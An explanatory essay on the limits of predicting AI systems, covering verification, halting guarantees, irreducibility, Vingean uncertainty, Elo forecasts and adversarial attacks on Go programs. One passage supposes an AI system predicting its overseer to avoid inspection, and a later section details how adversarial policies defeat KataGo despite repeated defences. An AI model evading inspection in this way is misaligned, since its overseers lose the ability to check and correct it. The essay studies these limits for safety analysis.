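According to Kang and Kim, undecidability doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The theorem shows only that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Similarly, no procedure can decide which mathematical statements are provable, but mathematicians still prove theorems.

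A finite proof can cover endless behaviour by using an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the forbidden event. For example, a program might have a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step, and open a safe only if the counter is odd. The counter starts even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so we know without running the program that the safe will stay closed forever. Verified software relies on proofs of this kind.

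Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers have used formal verification in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think it would need all of this to help us with epidemics or poverty.

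Writing the counter program in any general-purpose language wouldn't make it harder to prove safe. Describing the world mathematically is a more serious problem, because a proof needs a definition of harm and a model of what the system can affect, and either could be wrong. Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a safety proof: the proof-checking software accepts only valid proofs, the underlying mathematics is consistent, the definition captures what people mean by safety, and the deployed system matches the model. Some safe programs also can't be proved safe in a given mathematical theory. These are good reasons to expect that proofs about advanced AI will be hard to get and limited in scope, but they don't show that such proofs are impossible.

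An impossibility claim about AI has to cover every possible design. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky making this point, and grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, arguing that technology will eventually force us to face it. But proving that the general problem is unsolvable doesn't show which systems between these two extremes people can verify.

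### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose to avoid the halting problem by building AI that is guaranteed to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, it has 2^*L* possible inputs. Given a function that determines whether an output is acceptable, a program could in principle run the network on every input and test every output. The program would always finish and correctly determine whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output.

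Checking every input is also hopeless in practice, because an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, can take roughly 10^301 values. Melo and colleagues accept this and suggest a method that takes less computation and requires no prediction. The judging function runs alongside the network and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable output if someone can write the judging function, which they identify as the main difficulty.

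Current AI agents don't stay within a fixed number of operations. A language model produces text one piece at a time and normally stops when it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. But an agent runs the model repeatedly, acting and checking the result each time, and this loop may never end even if each run of the model does. A counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps guarantees that it ends.

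They also suggest giving the AI an objective with a time penalty that grows until no reward is worth continuing for. This is a weaker guarantee than the counter because the penalty stops only an AI that pursues the objective its designers specified, and their paper is about whether an AI does so.

If a system is guaranteed to halt, it is possible in principle to determine whether its behaviour is acceptable, although, as Melo and colleagues say, the guarantee doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. The remaining problem is how much computation it takes to find out. Melo and colleagues recommend a limit on the order of 2^80 execution steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would complete 2^80 steps in about two weeks, which is at least conceivable.

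Suppose every program must finish within *T* steps. A checker can find out whether a program performs a forbidden operation by running it in isolation for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on at least one program. Otherwise, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict before time runs out.

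He tried this with eight checkers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Some checkers simulated part of the program's run, one searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one flipped a coin. Each of the seven faster checkers was wrong, at every time limit, about the program written to defeat it. The eighth checker simulated the whole run and was always right.

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't arise for them. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever, so a perfect forecast is possible in principle. But with billions of bits, as Kang and Kim note, nobody could ever check all the states, so finite memory doesn't make a perfect forecast any more achievable in practice.

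Practical checkers avoid the worst case by leaving some programs undecided. Pérez-Acle's examples include the software that decides which small extension programs can run in the core of an operating system. It allows the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

### When there is no shortcut

Unlike the halting problem, which concerns an unlimited future, Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* concerns how much computation it takes to predict a system's state at a definite moment. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that a process is irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. A planet's simple orbit is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position in any year directly. Wolfram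 suggested that irreducibility explains why people find complex systems so hard to understand. Chaos, in which small errors about the starting state grow, is a separate obstacle, since a process can be irreducible even when we know its starting state exactly.

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some quickly settle or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most of the complex ones are irreducible.

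Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a forecaster who wants less detail can do better. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, which discards information. Then they looked for a new rule that would predict the block values correctly. For blocks of *N* cells, running the new rule for one step on the block values has to give the same result as running the original rule for *N* steps on the cells and then converting them to block values. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 automata.

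Rule 146 is a good example. Its cells look almost random, but we can group them into blocks of three and give a block the value 1 only if all three cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Every unbroken run of 1s therefore loses a block from each end at every step, so a run of 100 blocks will be gone after 50 steps of rule 128, which is 150 steps of rule 146. We can calculate this directly, although we still can't say what values the individual cells will have then.

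Not all of the 240 automata with coarse versions become easier to predict, because a coarse version can be as complicated as the original. Rule 105, for instance, turns into rule 150, which is comparably complex. Also, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible in the first place.

Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible. The easily predictable version they found of it is trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If we give blocks with this sequence the value 1 and all others 0, every block has the value 0 after one step, so the forecast is certain but gives us almost no information.

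They also combine rule 110 and rule 128 in one system to show that an irreducible automaton can have a more informative coarse version. Each cell holds a letter that follows one rule and a digit that follows the other, and a forecaster who ignores the letters can predict the digits. This proves the point in principle, but the letters and digits don't affect each other. They don't know whether the search failed for the other 16 automata because of limited computing power or for a deeper reason.

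So a system whose details are irreducible can still have a predictable outcome. But asking for less detail doesn't always make the question easy. "Will this program ever stop?" has a one-word answer, and it is the original example of a question that no general method can settle. A forecaster has to find a coarse description that is both predictable and worth knowing about, and for rule 110 the search found only one that was predictable.

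### Predictors and the sequences that defeat them

Shane Legg showed in 2006 that simple predictors that learn from the past fail on some sequences not much more complex than themselves.

For any program that guesses the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong. We run the program at each step and write down the opposite of its guess. Suppose it guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and we write 0. Continuing this way gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the pattern is easy to continue.

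A better predictor would learn the alternation, but the same method yields another sequence that this predictor always gets wrong. If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something, the new sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and reversing each guess. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

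Under this limit, no simple forecaster is guaranteed to learn to predict every agent more complex than itself, but many complex agents may still be easy to predict. Complexity in this sense also isn't the same as ability, since a long table of random numbers is very complex but can't do anything.

### An agent that learns the forecast

In these sequences, every digit depends on what the predictor would guess. Philosophers call a similar case the paradox of predictability. In the version associated with Michael Scriven, an agent learns what someone has predicted it will do and then does the opposite.

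The agent needn't be clever or have free will. A lamp could be wired to turn off when someone announces "the lamp will be on", and to turn on when someone announces "the lamp will be off". A forecaster who knows everything about the wiring still can't announce a correct forecast, but can predict the lamp perfectly by writing the forecast down and keeping it private. For example, a forecaster who is about to announce "on" should write "off".

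This paradox therefore depends on disclosure, and also on how the agent responds. Suppose a city announces that *f*% of drivers will use a bridge, and (80 − 0.6*f*)% then use it, because drivers avoid the bridge when they expect it to be busy. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, since only 32% would use the bridge, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a number that will be correct after it is announced. No such forecast exists for the lamp, because it always does the opposite of what is announced.

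An agent with a goal usually has no reason to behave like the lamp. A grandmaster who hears that everyone expects her to win won't lose on purpose to prove them wrong, and she may well play a predicted move if it is still the best one. She would change the move only if it became worse because her opponent expected it. Disclosure can therefore invalidate a forecast of her moves without invalidating the forecast that she will win.

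Keeping a forecast secret isn't always enough, because the agent may be able to work it out. The programs that defeated Pérez-Acle's checkers never received a forecast. They contained a copy of the checker and computed its verdict themselves. To do this, an agent must know the forecaster's method and have enough time to run it before acting. The checker that simulated the whole run was safe because the program ran out of time before it could learn the verdict. A forecaster who uses a secret method, or more computation than the agent can perform before acting, is also safe.

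### Two agents that predict each other

Prediction can also fail when neither side tells the other anything. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players correctly predicted the other's choice and acted on the prediction to win, the coins would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. So at least one player must predict wrongly or fail to act on the prediction.

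The players can avoid this problem by choosing at random. If both toss their coins, each can correctly give the other a 50% chance of showing heads. These forecasts are calibrated but don't help either player win. Playing many rounds doesn't necessarily help, because each player reacts to the other's past choices, which changes the behaviour the other is trying to learn.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the unpredictability of rational agents as a proven theorem, which they class among the limits on what anyone can infer from experience. They mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven, but not rigorously, and question the definition of "superhuman".

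In matching pennies, where the players' interests conflict, they can't both predict each other perfectly, but one can perfectly predict the other. The game doesn't apply to a forecaster who only watches an AI system and whose forecast doesn't affect it. It may apply to an overseer who uses forecasts to decide when to inspect a system, if the system gains from avoiding inspection and can predict the overseer.

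### Predicting discoveries

Karl Popper argued that nobody can fully predict what people will know in the future. To predict the content of a discovery that someone will make next year, a forecaster would have to state it now, and then it would already be known. Since the course of history depends partly on what people know, nobody can fully predict that either. The argument doesn't require that the prediction be disclosed or that the forecaster compete with whoever is being predicted.

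The argument resembles Vinge's difficulty in writing a superhuman character, and it would apply equally to discoveries by AI systems and by human scientists. But it concerns only predictions of a discovery's content. Anyone can predict that the next record-breaking prime number will be odd and larger than the current record, without knowing which number it will be. Similarly, a forecaster might have good grounds to predict that an AI system will soon find a proof, even if the forecaster couldn't write that proof.

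## How can an outcome be easier to predict than the actions behind it?

An outcome can be easier to predict than the actions behind it when an agent chooses those actions because they lead to that outcome. A forecaster who knows the agent's goal, and knows that the agent is capable enough to achieve it, can predict the outcome without working out the actions. This is the reasoning behind Vingean uncertainty. But some outcomes are predictable because nearly everything that could happen leads to them. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these two reasons.

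### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a local friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He doesn't know the streets, so at each junction he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Yet he is confident, even before he gets into the car, that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to make completely different turns.

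Yudkowsky contrasts this with two more familiar ways of predicting. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by starting from the planets' current positions and running a model forward step by step. Simpler problems sometimes have a formula that skips the steps. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is an even number. The formula also gives the answer for any minute in between. The passenger can predict where the journey will end but none of the turns, and doesn't need to know where it starts.

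To predict arriving at the airport on time, the passenger needs to know that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city well enough to drive across it. The passenger can know all this without knowing any of the streets.

The psychologist William James described the same pattern in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go round it. A frog at the bottom of a jar of water swims straight up for air. If someone turns another jar of water upside down over the frog, it explores until it finds its way down and out under the rim. The frog can change its path to reach the same end, which the filings can't do. James took this as the mark of a mind, but he also reported experiments in which frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escaped in the same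 way, so very little intelligence may be enough.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post goes further and says the drive isn't strange, because every control system works this way. A thermostat set to 20°C measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to correct it. We can therefore predict the temperature for as long as the thermostat works, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

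The commenter is right that an agent doesn't have to be clever for its outcome to be easier to predict than its actions. But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict only because the weather is. A forecaster who knew the outside temperature and the number of people inside could easily work out when it would switch on and off. The passenger also lacks facts, having no map. A club player watching a grandmaster has all the facts and still can't work out the next move. Vingean uncertainty concerns agents like the grandmaster, so we need to explain how someone who can't tell good moves from bad ones can still be sure of the result.

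### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If the forecaster gives a certain knight move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. The forecaster's predictions for each move are therefore the same for both players. But we should still expect Deep Blue to beat a strong human and RandomBlue to lose.

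A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Each position has two moves, A and B, and exactly one of them wins. The forecaster can't tell which and gives each a 50% chance. A perfect player always picks the winning move, while RandomBlue picks each move with 50% probability.

| What happens | Perfect player | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A, and A is the winning move | 50% | 25% |
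| Picks A, but B is the winning move | 0% | 25% |
| Picks B, but A is the winning move | 0% | 25% |
| Picks B, and B is the winning move | 50% | 25% |

Each player picks A half the time, and A is the winning move half the time. Unlike RandomBlue's choice, the perfect player's choice depends on which move wins, so it is correlated with the move's value.

Suppose the game consists of ten such choices, and a single mistake loses it. The perfect player always wins. RandomBlue wins only if it happens to pick the right move all ten times, a chance of 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The forecaster has the same chance of predicting all ten of the perfect player's moves. So the forecaster can be certain that the perfect player will win while having almost no chance of predicting all the moves it will make.

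Real players make mistakes, and under these harsh rules even a low error rate matters a lot. A player who chooses correctly 99% of the time gets through all ten choices in about 90% of games, and one who chooses correctly 90% of the time does so in about 35%.

RandomBlue would do badly at real chess for the same reason. A forecaster who can't always recognise a losing move has to give some probability to losing moves. If those moves get a total of 5% on each turn, RandomBlue avoids them for 40 moves in only about 13% of games.

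Drifting between plans does not explain why RandomBlue loses. A human player who started an attack on one move and abandoned it on the next would suffer for it, but most chess programs also choose each move afresh from the current position, without remembering a plan, and they play superbly. RandomBlue also loses the two-move game, where there are no plans to abandon.

Forecasters would badly underestimate Deep Blue if they estimated its chances by imagining many games and picking each of its moves according to their own probabilities, because they would be imagining RandomBlue's games. The same thing can happen when people write step-by-step scenarios about a capable agent, which is Vinge's difficulty with superhuman characters.

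#### Where logical omniscience comes in

A logically omniscient forecaster, who knows every consequence of what they know, would find no difference between the two players. Given the rules and Deep Blue's program, this forecaster would give a probability of 100% to the move Deep Blue was about to play. RandomBlue would then play that move too, so the two would win and lose the same games. In general, RandomBlue plays better when the forecaster has a better understanding of chess.

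An ordinary forecaster believes that whichever move Deep Blue plays is probably a good one, and a list of probabilities for its moves doesn't include that belief. In chess, this belief adds information only because the forecaster hasn't worked out what the moves lead to. In the airport example, a passenger without a map couldn't deduce the turns even with perfect reasoning. The friend's choices are still correlated with where the roads go, so the forecast of arrival works in the same way.

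### What a surprising move tells the forecaster

Because a strong player's choices are correlated with the value of the moves, a surprising choice should also change the forecaster's view of which move is best. Suppose the forecaster favors move A and gives B only a 10% chance of being the winning move. If a player who finds the winning move 99% of the time, whichever it is, then plays B, the forecaster should conclude that B is probably the winning move.

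In 1,000 positions like this one, B wins in about 100, and the player picks it in 99 of them. A wins in the other 900, and the player picks B in 9 of those. So the player picks B 108 times and is right 99 times, or about 92% of the time. After seeing the player pick B, the forecaster should be fairly sure that B wins, even without understanding why. If RandomBlue plays B, the forecaster learns nothing about the position, and the chance that B wins is still 10%.

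How far to trust the surprising move depends on how good the player is:

| How often the player finds the winning move | Chance that B wins, once the player has picked it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The break-even point is 90%, the same as the forecaster's confidence in A. If the player is less reliable than that, an odd-looking move is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. So a chess teacher who sees a pupil make a strange move is usually right to suspect a blunder. The pupil would usually be wrong to suspect one from the teacher, who is more likely to have seen something the pupil missed.

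In this example, a surprising move from a strong player should make the forecaster less confident that the player will win. Before the move, the forecaster thinks the player has a 99% chance of finding the winning move. This rises to 99.9% if the player picks A, as expected, and falls to 92% if the player picks B.

The conclusion does hold in positions that aren't simply won or lost. Suppose move A is solid and leaves the player with a 60% chance of winning the game. Move B is either a blunder that leaves a 10% chance or a brilliant move that raises it to 95%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a blunder. A player who never misjudges such a choice will play B only if it is brilliant, so the forecaster should expect a win with 60% probability after seeing A and 95% after seeing B. If RandomBlue plays B, the forecaster should expect a win with only 18.5% probability.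 When a very strong player makes a surprising move, the forecaster should raise their estimate of that player's chance of winning, because the player has found something better than the move the forecaster thought was best.

### Turning skill into a forecast

*Belief in Intelligence* begins with the question of what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to see the difference in their moves. He would predict the same move for either player, the best one he could find, so his belief that Kasparov is better can't be a prediction about moves.

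His solution is that believing Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end. The more strongly he believes it, the more probability he puts on "Kasparov wins", and the less on a draw or a win for Mr. G. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, but it is still a real forecast because a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

Chess players have a way of putting a number on such forecasts. The Elo system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

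expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. This is the formula that the international chess federation sets out in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025).

| Rating difference *D* | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

For *D* = 400, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the players' expected scores by 10, as ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

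An expected score isn't the same as a chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The stronger player avoids defeat in 91 games in the first case and in all 100 in the second.

The formula doesn't include the moves, the openings, either player's style or how good the players are in absolute terms. It gives 0.50 for two equally rated beginners and for two equally rated world-class players. The forecast gets close to 0 or 1 only when there is a large gap between the players' ratings, which is the competence margin in chess.

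The formula's predictions can also be wrong. FIDE found that results didn't match the probabilities in its handbook. After an analysis in 2023, it compressed the rating scale on 1 March 2024 so that expected scores would match the table again. FIDE could find and fix the error because it had the results of a great many games between rated players, and few other kinds of agent have a record like that.

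### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage that gives two easy calls. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt. Adler's review of the book explains easy calls as forecasts of where a system will settle, whatever path it takes.

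Another of the book's easy calls is that the chess program Stockfish will beat you. Yampolskiy similarly writes that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps, just as they can usually predict the outcome of a physical process without knowing what particular atoms do.

All of these forecasts skip the details, but they work for different reasons. In a lottery where players choose 6 numbers out of 49, you will probably lose because only one of the nearly 14 million possible combinations wins the jackpot. The ice melts because hardly any of the ways the molecules could share the heat leave a cold solid lump in the middle of hot water. In both cases the details cancel out and nothing aims at the result, which we can call *averaging*. We can call it *steering* when something picks the details in order to bring about the result.

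We can tell them apart with RandomBlue, by replacing each step with a random draw from the forecaster's own probabilities and seeing whether the forecast of the outcome changes. Your chances of winning the lottery stay the same if a machine picks your numbers at random, but if a random number generator replaces the friend at every junction, the passenger can no longer expect to reach the destination.

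The test also answers an objection to Yudkowsky's account. A commenter points out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replies that you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from the chance of it going left or right at each bumper. To predict that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the chance of each move.

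Chess provides an example of averaging. A player who picks legal moves at random will almost certainly lose to a competent opponent, because so many sequences of moves lose, and each surprising move makes defeat more likely. So unpredictable moves and a predictable result don't prove that an agent is intelligent.

#### Why the difference matters

A forecast based on averaging, such as that an ice cube will melt in hot water, doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but a forecast based on steering can reverse if the forecaster has the goal wrong. A friend who secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight knows the roads and drives as well as one who wants to help, and will very probably make the passenger miss it.

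Steering can also make predictions based on averaging fail. Someone who wants to keep the ice cube can move it from the glass to a freezer, and someone who has bribed the lottery's operators may well hold the winning ticket. So a forecast that relies on most possibilities agreeing also assumes that no capable agent is working to bring about one of the exceptions.

People are right to be confident that ice will melt, but for these reasons that doesn't by itself justify the same confidence in forecasts about agents. Quirk similarly objects that the physics analogy makes such forecasts seem almost as certain as natural law. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to. The first claim is about the competence margin and the second is about the goal, so strong evidence for one is little evidence for the other.

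Predictions that rely on averaging can still fail. The book's list of easy calls includes one from 1972, that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

Many forecasts combine steering and averaging. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of only 0.64, so a single game is hard to predict. If no games are drawn and each is independent, the same player has a better than 99% chance of winning most of a 100-game match. Steering gives the player a small advantage in each game, and averaging over the games makes the match result nearly certain.

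### What counts as steering

Flint's *The ground of optimization* makes the idea of steering more precise by defining an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin has limits, though. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program heads for −1.414, the other square root of 2.

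A team building a house is a larger example. If somebody knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it. They may finish later and use different bricks, but the house will still match the plans. A forecaster can predict the house from the plans without predicting which builder will lay which brick.

Flint contrasts these with two systems that don't qualify. If someone moves one ball while several are bouncing around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit instead of tending back to the old one. The satellite's path is very predictable, but a forecaster has to calculate it from the satellite's position and speed, and recalculate it after each nudge.

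Ice melting in hot water doesn't fit the definition because its target is too large, even though the ice will still melt if someone stirs the water or moves the cube. Flint makes this point about the universe as a whole, which is drifting towards maximum entropy, the most disordered condition. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to that condition, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. We can predict that a system will end up in a condition that covers nearly all of its possible states without knowing what steers it.

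Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be, so the definition has no exact cutoff. It also includes things that don't make choices, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it is placed, even if someone pushes it on the way down. Flint accepts this as a weak case and then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball on its own stops there, like James's iron filings behind the card, but the robot can lift it over. On this view, a system steers more strongly if it can overcome more kinds of obstacle.

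The robot makes the ball more likely to reach the bottom despite barriers, but it also adds new ways to fail. Cutting a wire could disable it. A tiny change to its memory could reverse its goal, so that it carried the ball to the top of the hill and overcame obstacles just as skilfully. No change that small would make a ball on its own roll uphill. A forecaster who relies on an agent to steer toward an outcome can therefore ignore most details of the surroundings, but has to be right about a few details inside the agent.

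### What the forecaster has to know

The airport drive, the chess ratings and Flint's examples suggest five conditions for predicting an outcome from an agent's goal. Each can fail, but when all five hold, the forecaster can usually predict the outcome without predicting the agent's actions.

- The forecaster knows the goal, and the goal doesn't change before the outcome. The passenger has to know that the friend is heading for the airport and won't decide halfway to go to the beach. When the goal is unknown, other methods may still support weaker forecasts.
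- The agent has a competence margin large enough to absorb mistakes and bad luck.
- The target is within reach. No driver can cover 200 kilometres in half an hour on ordinary roads, and no chess player can checkmate with only a king left.
- The agent gets feedback, meaning that it can see how things are going and change what it does next.
- No equally capable opponent is steering towards something else. When two players have the same rating, knowing that each is trying to win doesn't tell us who will.

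Feedback can make an outcome easier to predict by more than one might expect. Suppose a driver taking a passenger to the airport has to get through 20 junctions and has a 10% chance of going wrong at each. If one wrong turn ruined the trip, the passenger would reach the airport about 12% of the time. But if the driver notices each mistake and gets back on the route in two minutes, a trip with ten minutes to spare can absorb five wrong turns, and the passenger catches the flight about 99% of the time. The driver is equally careless in both cases, but in the second can correct mistakes and has enough slack to do so.

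An agent can do without feedback if it knows enough in advance. A model railway builder can lay the track, start the train and leave the room. But in most tasks, something happens that the agent didn't expect. A grandmaster who had to write down all 40 moves before the game would find the list useless after the opponent's first surprising reply. Feedback also makes actions harder to predict, because the agent's next step depends on events that haven't happened yet.

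The conditions partly compensate for one another. A large enough competence margin makes up for poor feedback, and a generous deadline makes up for a small margin. But none of them makes up for the forecaster being wrong about the agent's goal, because extra competence then takes the agent further from the predicted outcome.

A forecaster can learn whether the conditions hold from an agent's record or from its design. People could tell from Kasparov's results that he could beat ordinary grandmasters, even if they knew nothing about how he did it. Deep Blue's programmers also had evidence from its design, because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. The passenger has less evidence, perhaps only the friend's word and knowing that the friend lives there.

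Uncertainty about the conditions also adds up. If a forecaster is 95% sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, the forecaster should be only about 77% sure that all five hold. When a chess program plays a club player, each condition is close to certain, so the forecast that the program will win is too.

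## When does the prediction of the outcome fail?

A forecaster who is right about an agent's goal can still be wrong about whether the agent will reach it, because another condition for predicting the outcome may fail. Most of the evidence comes from games, because they have clear results and people have usually forecast them beforehand.

### Misjudging who is stronger

In October 2015, AlphaGo won every game of a match against the European Go champion, Fan Hui. Until then, the Go community had thought computers would need a few generations to catch up with people, according to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*.

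A few weeks before their match in March 2016, AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst (Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016)). He had good reasons, since he judged from the October games that the program was a few levels below him and thought it hadn't had enough time to improve. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that other experts also found errors in those games, particularly a lack of awareness of the whole board. It also reports that Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances.

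The day before the match, after hearing how AlphaGo's algorithm worked, Lee was less sure of a clean sweep. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) quotes him as saying he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. He still expected to win the match because he thought AI would struggle to match human intuition (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*).

*AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee had first predicted that he would win 4–1 at worst.

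The result is much stronger evidence against Lee Sedol's forecast than against Hajin Lee's. If Lee Sedol had a 90% chance of winning each game, independently of the others, AlphaGo would win at least four of the five games in only about 1 match in 2,200. If the players were equal, it would do so in 19% of matches.

The match was consistent with the rule that the more capable player usually wins. Lee applied the rule correctly but was wrong about which player was more capable. His evidence was five months old, and outsiders didn't know how much the program had improved since October. AlphaGo's clean sweep against Fan also showed only that it was much stronger than Fan, not how much stronger. Lee did expect the program to catch up, and said that the result would be really hard to guess in a year or two, but it caught up sooner than he expected.

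### A weakness that ordinary opponents don't find

Even a correct estimate of an agent's strength can lead to a wrong prediction of the outcome, because the agent may be much weaker against one kind of opponent. The best-documented case is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network to see which moves it favoured. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

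In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move. A visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations, and a few dozen per move are enough for superhuman play. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

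But the adversary is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats even professionals. Elo ratings rank players in a single order, so they can't represent three players who beat one another in a circle, and a forecast based on them would get one of these pairings badly wrong.

A strong human amateur can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, who worked on the study and ranks one level below the top amateurs (Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*), learned it from records of the adversary's games. He then beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play (Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*). He also won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, Wang and colleagues say, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine described the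 method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn (Mezha.Media, citing the *Financial Times*). Nobody seems to have measured how well a beginner would do with it.

#### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a later version using only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

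In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was training on many more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had already done. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new exploit and another copy of KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each finished defence.

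| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
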